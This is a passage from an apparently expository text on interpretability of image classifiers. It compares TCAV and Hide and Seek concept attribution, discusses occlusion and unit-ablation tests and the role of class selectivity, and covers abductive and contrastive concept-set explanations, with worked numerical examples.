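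Some of TCAV's disadvantage may come from its images. For COCO-Stuff, TCAV's concept images came from a version of Broden, while Hide and Seek's came from COCO-Stuff itself. Tokas and colleagues found 27 mislabelled concepts in that version of Broden and left them out. On CelebA, where both methods used images from the same collection, TCAV did much better than on COCO-Stuff. Switching Hide and Seek to two other collections of faces lowered its correlation from 0.615 to 0.571 with one and 0.463 with the other, both still well above TCAV's 0.319.

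### Is the comparison circular?

The correct answers in this comparison come from covering concepts and measuring the change in probability. Hide and Seek works the same way, so any errors it shares with the test will make it look more accurate than it is. TCAV instead estimates the effect of adding a little more of a concept, so its estimate could be correct and still disagree with the test.

Tokas and colleagues acknowledge the similarity and report another experiment. They added a block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0% and 100% of the training images and trained a new network at each percentage. The more often the block appeared, the more a network could rely on it and the less on real concepts such as hair or glasses. The average attribution of the real concepts should therefore fall as the percentage rises.

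Hide and Seek's average attribution correlated with the measure of reliance on real concepts at 0.85 for CelebA and 0.82 for COCO-Stuff. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, and neither was significant. The paper describes the calculation once with four levels of the block and once with eleven, but the reported p-values fit only eleven.

This test is less circular because the researchers controlled the cue during training, but it checks only the average attribution over all concepts. A method that gave hair, glasses and hats the same attribution would pass if that value fell as the block became more common. The experiment therefore supports the claim that Hide and Seek detects declining reliance on real concepts, but gives little evidence about whether it ranks them correctly.

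Tokas and colleagues note that a solid black patch over part of an image looks unnatural and may affect the network regardless of what it covers. Blurring avoids this but leaves much of the original colour. Using black patches to determine the correct answers could also favour some concepts over others, since a black patch changes blond hair far more than black hair.

A patch also hides everything else underneath it. Covering the mouth to remove a smile also removes lipstick and part of a beard. If a network recognises men by the absence of lipstick, covering smiling mouths could change its output even if it does not use smiles. Retouching the image so that only the expression changes would be a better test. The method cannot test properties without a location, such as lighting.

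### What happens when a unit is missing?

Researchers can also remove part of the network instead of part of the image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one unit's activation map to zero at a time and measured how much worse the network became. They compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

selectivity = (mean activation for the unit's strongest class − mean for all other classes) / (sum of these two means)

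A unit with a mean activation of 6 for zebras and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. Removing a unit tests how much the network relies on it, and in three networks, removing more selective units did not consistently do more damage. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.095. Removing selective units from a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet was no more harmful than removing others.

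These results concern classes, and Morcos and colleagues did not test whether they hold for features such as stripes or wheels. Some evidence suggests they may not. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study by Ukita in which removing units that respond strongly to edge orientation hurt accuracy more than removing less selective units.

Measuring only overall performance can also hide a large effect on one class. If removing a unit from a network with 1,000 equally common classes lowers accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy for each class and found that some units matter a great deal to particular classes. Units also affected specific classes more than random directions in activation space did. Freiesleben puts the loss in class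 accuracy at about 8% on average and 50% in one extreme case. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that other classes can gain accuracy when a selective unit is removed, which keeps overall accuracy steady.

Removing units one at a time can miss their importance if several do the same job. For example, if a car score equals the larger of two wheel detectors' activations and both are 5, removing either detector leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0. Freiesleben expects that removing all 37 "airplane" units from ResNet would have only a minor effect, because removing single units usually has only a minor effect. The wheel example shows why this doesn't follow, and testing the prediction would require removing all 37 units together.

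A removal test always replaces activations with some other value, and the choice of value also affects the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its average activation did more damage than setting it to zero.

Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training and found that networks do not need selective units, which can even impair performance (*Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, 2020). Later experiments in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* suggest that selectivity helps during the first passes through the training data. Neither result shows whether a trained network relies on its selective units.

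### Which sets of concepts are enough?

Concepts can stand in for one another just as units can, so testing them one by one can also miss concepts the network uses. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, search for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Both sets are minimal, meaning that they contain no superfluous concepts.

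Suppose a network predicts "zebra" if it detects stripes together with a mane or savannah grass, and an image contains all three:

| Kind of explanation | Sets |
|---|---|
| Abductive | {stripes, mane} and {stripes, savannah} |
| Contrastive | {stripes} and {mane, savannah} |

Erasing one concept at a time would reveal only that the network needs the stripes. Erasing the mane and the savannah together shows that it also needs one of those two.

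To erase a concept, Canizales and colleagues translate the network's activations into CLIP's space with a linear map, remove the component that belongs to the concept's text vector, translate the result back and run the remaining layers. This is difficult if concept vectors overlap. For example, activations of (3, 4) have a dot product of 3 with the vector for stripes, (1, 0), and 5 with the vector for a mane, (0.6, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4), which erases the stripes but also reduces the mane's dot product to 3.2. Keeping it at 5, as their method would, requires (0, 6.25), and the network may never have produced such activations.

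Another difficulty is that 300 concepts form 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, and proving that one set is enough would mean testing it with every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid those extra tests by assuming that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. They report evidence for this assumption, but it fails when a concept counts against the class. Suppose fur adds 7 to a rabbit score, ears add 4 and grass subtracts 2, and the network predicts "rabbit" above 6. The whole image scores 9 and fur alone scores 7, so fur appears to be enough, but restoring grass lowers the score to 5 and the network no longer predicts "rabbit".

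The researchers tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs of animals and objects and on satellite images. A single image could have hundreds or thousands of explanations. However, in the four cases they analysed most closely, such as correctly classified cars, five or fewer explanations covered every image under at least one erasure method. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more images than larger sets.

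Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged which concepts were relevant to each class. Most explanations contained at least some relevant concepts, but a few were strange: with CLIP as the classifier, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most widely applicable explanations for satellite images of annual crops. VGG19 had the most irrelevant concepts, which Canizales and colleagues suspect may be due to the linear maps rather than the network. One erasure method often changed VGG19's predictions even when there was nothing to erase, so they dropped that method for VGG19.

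Such results show that a prediction depends on the direction labelled "fairy", but not that the direction is related to fairies. Checking the label requires a decoding test on images with and without the concept.
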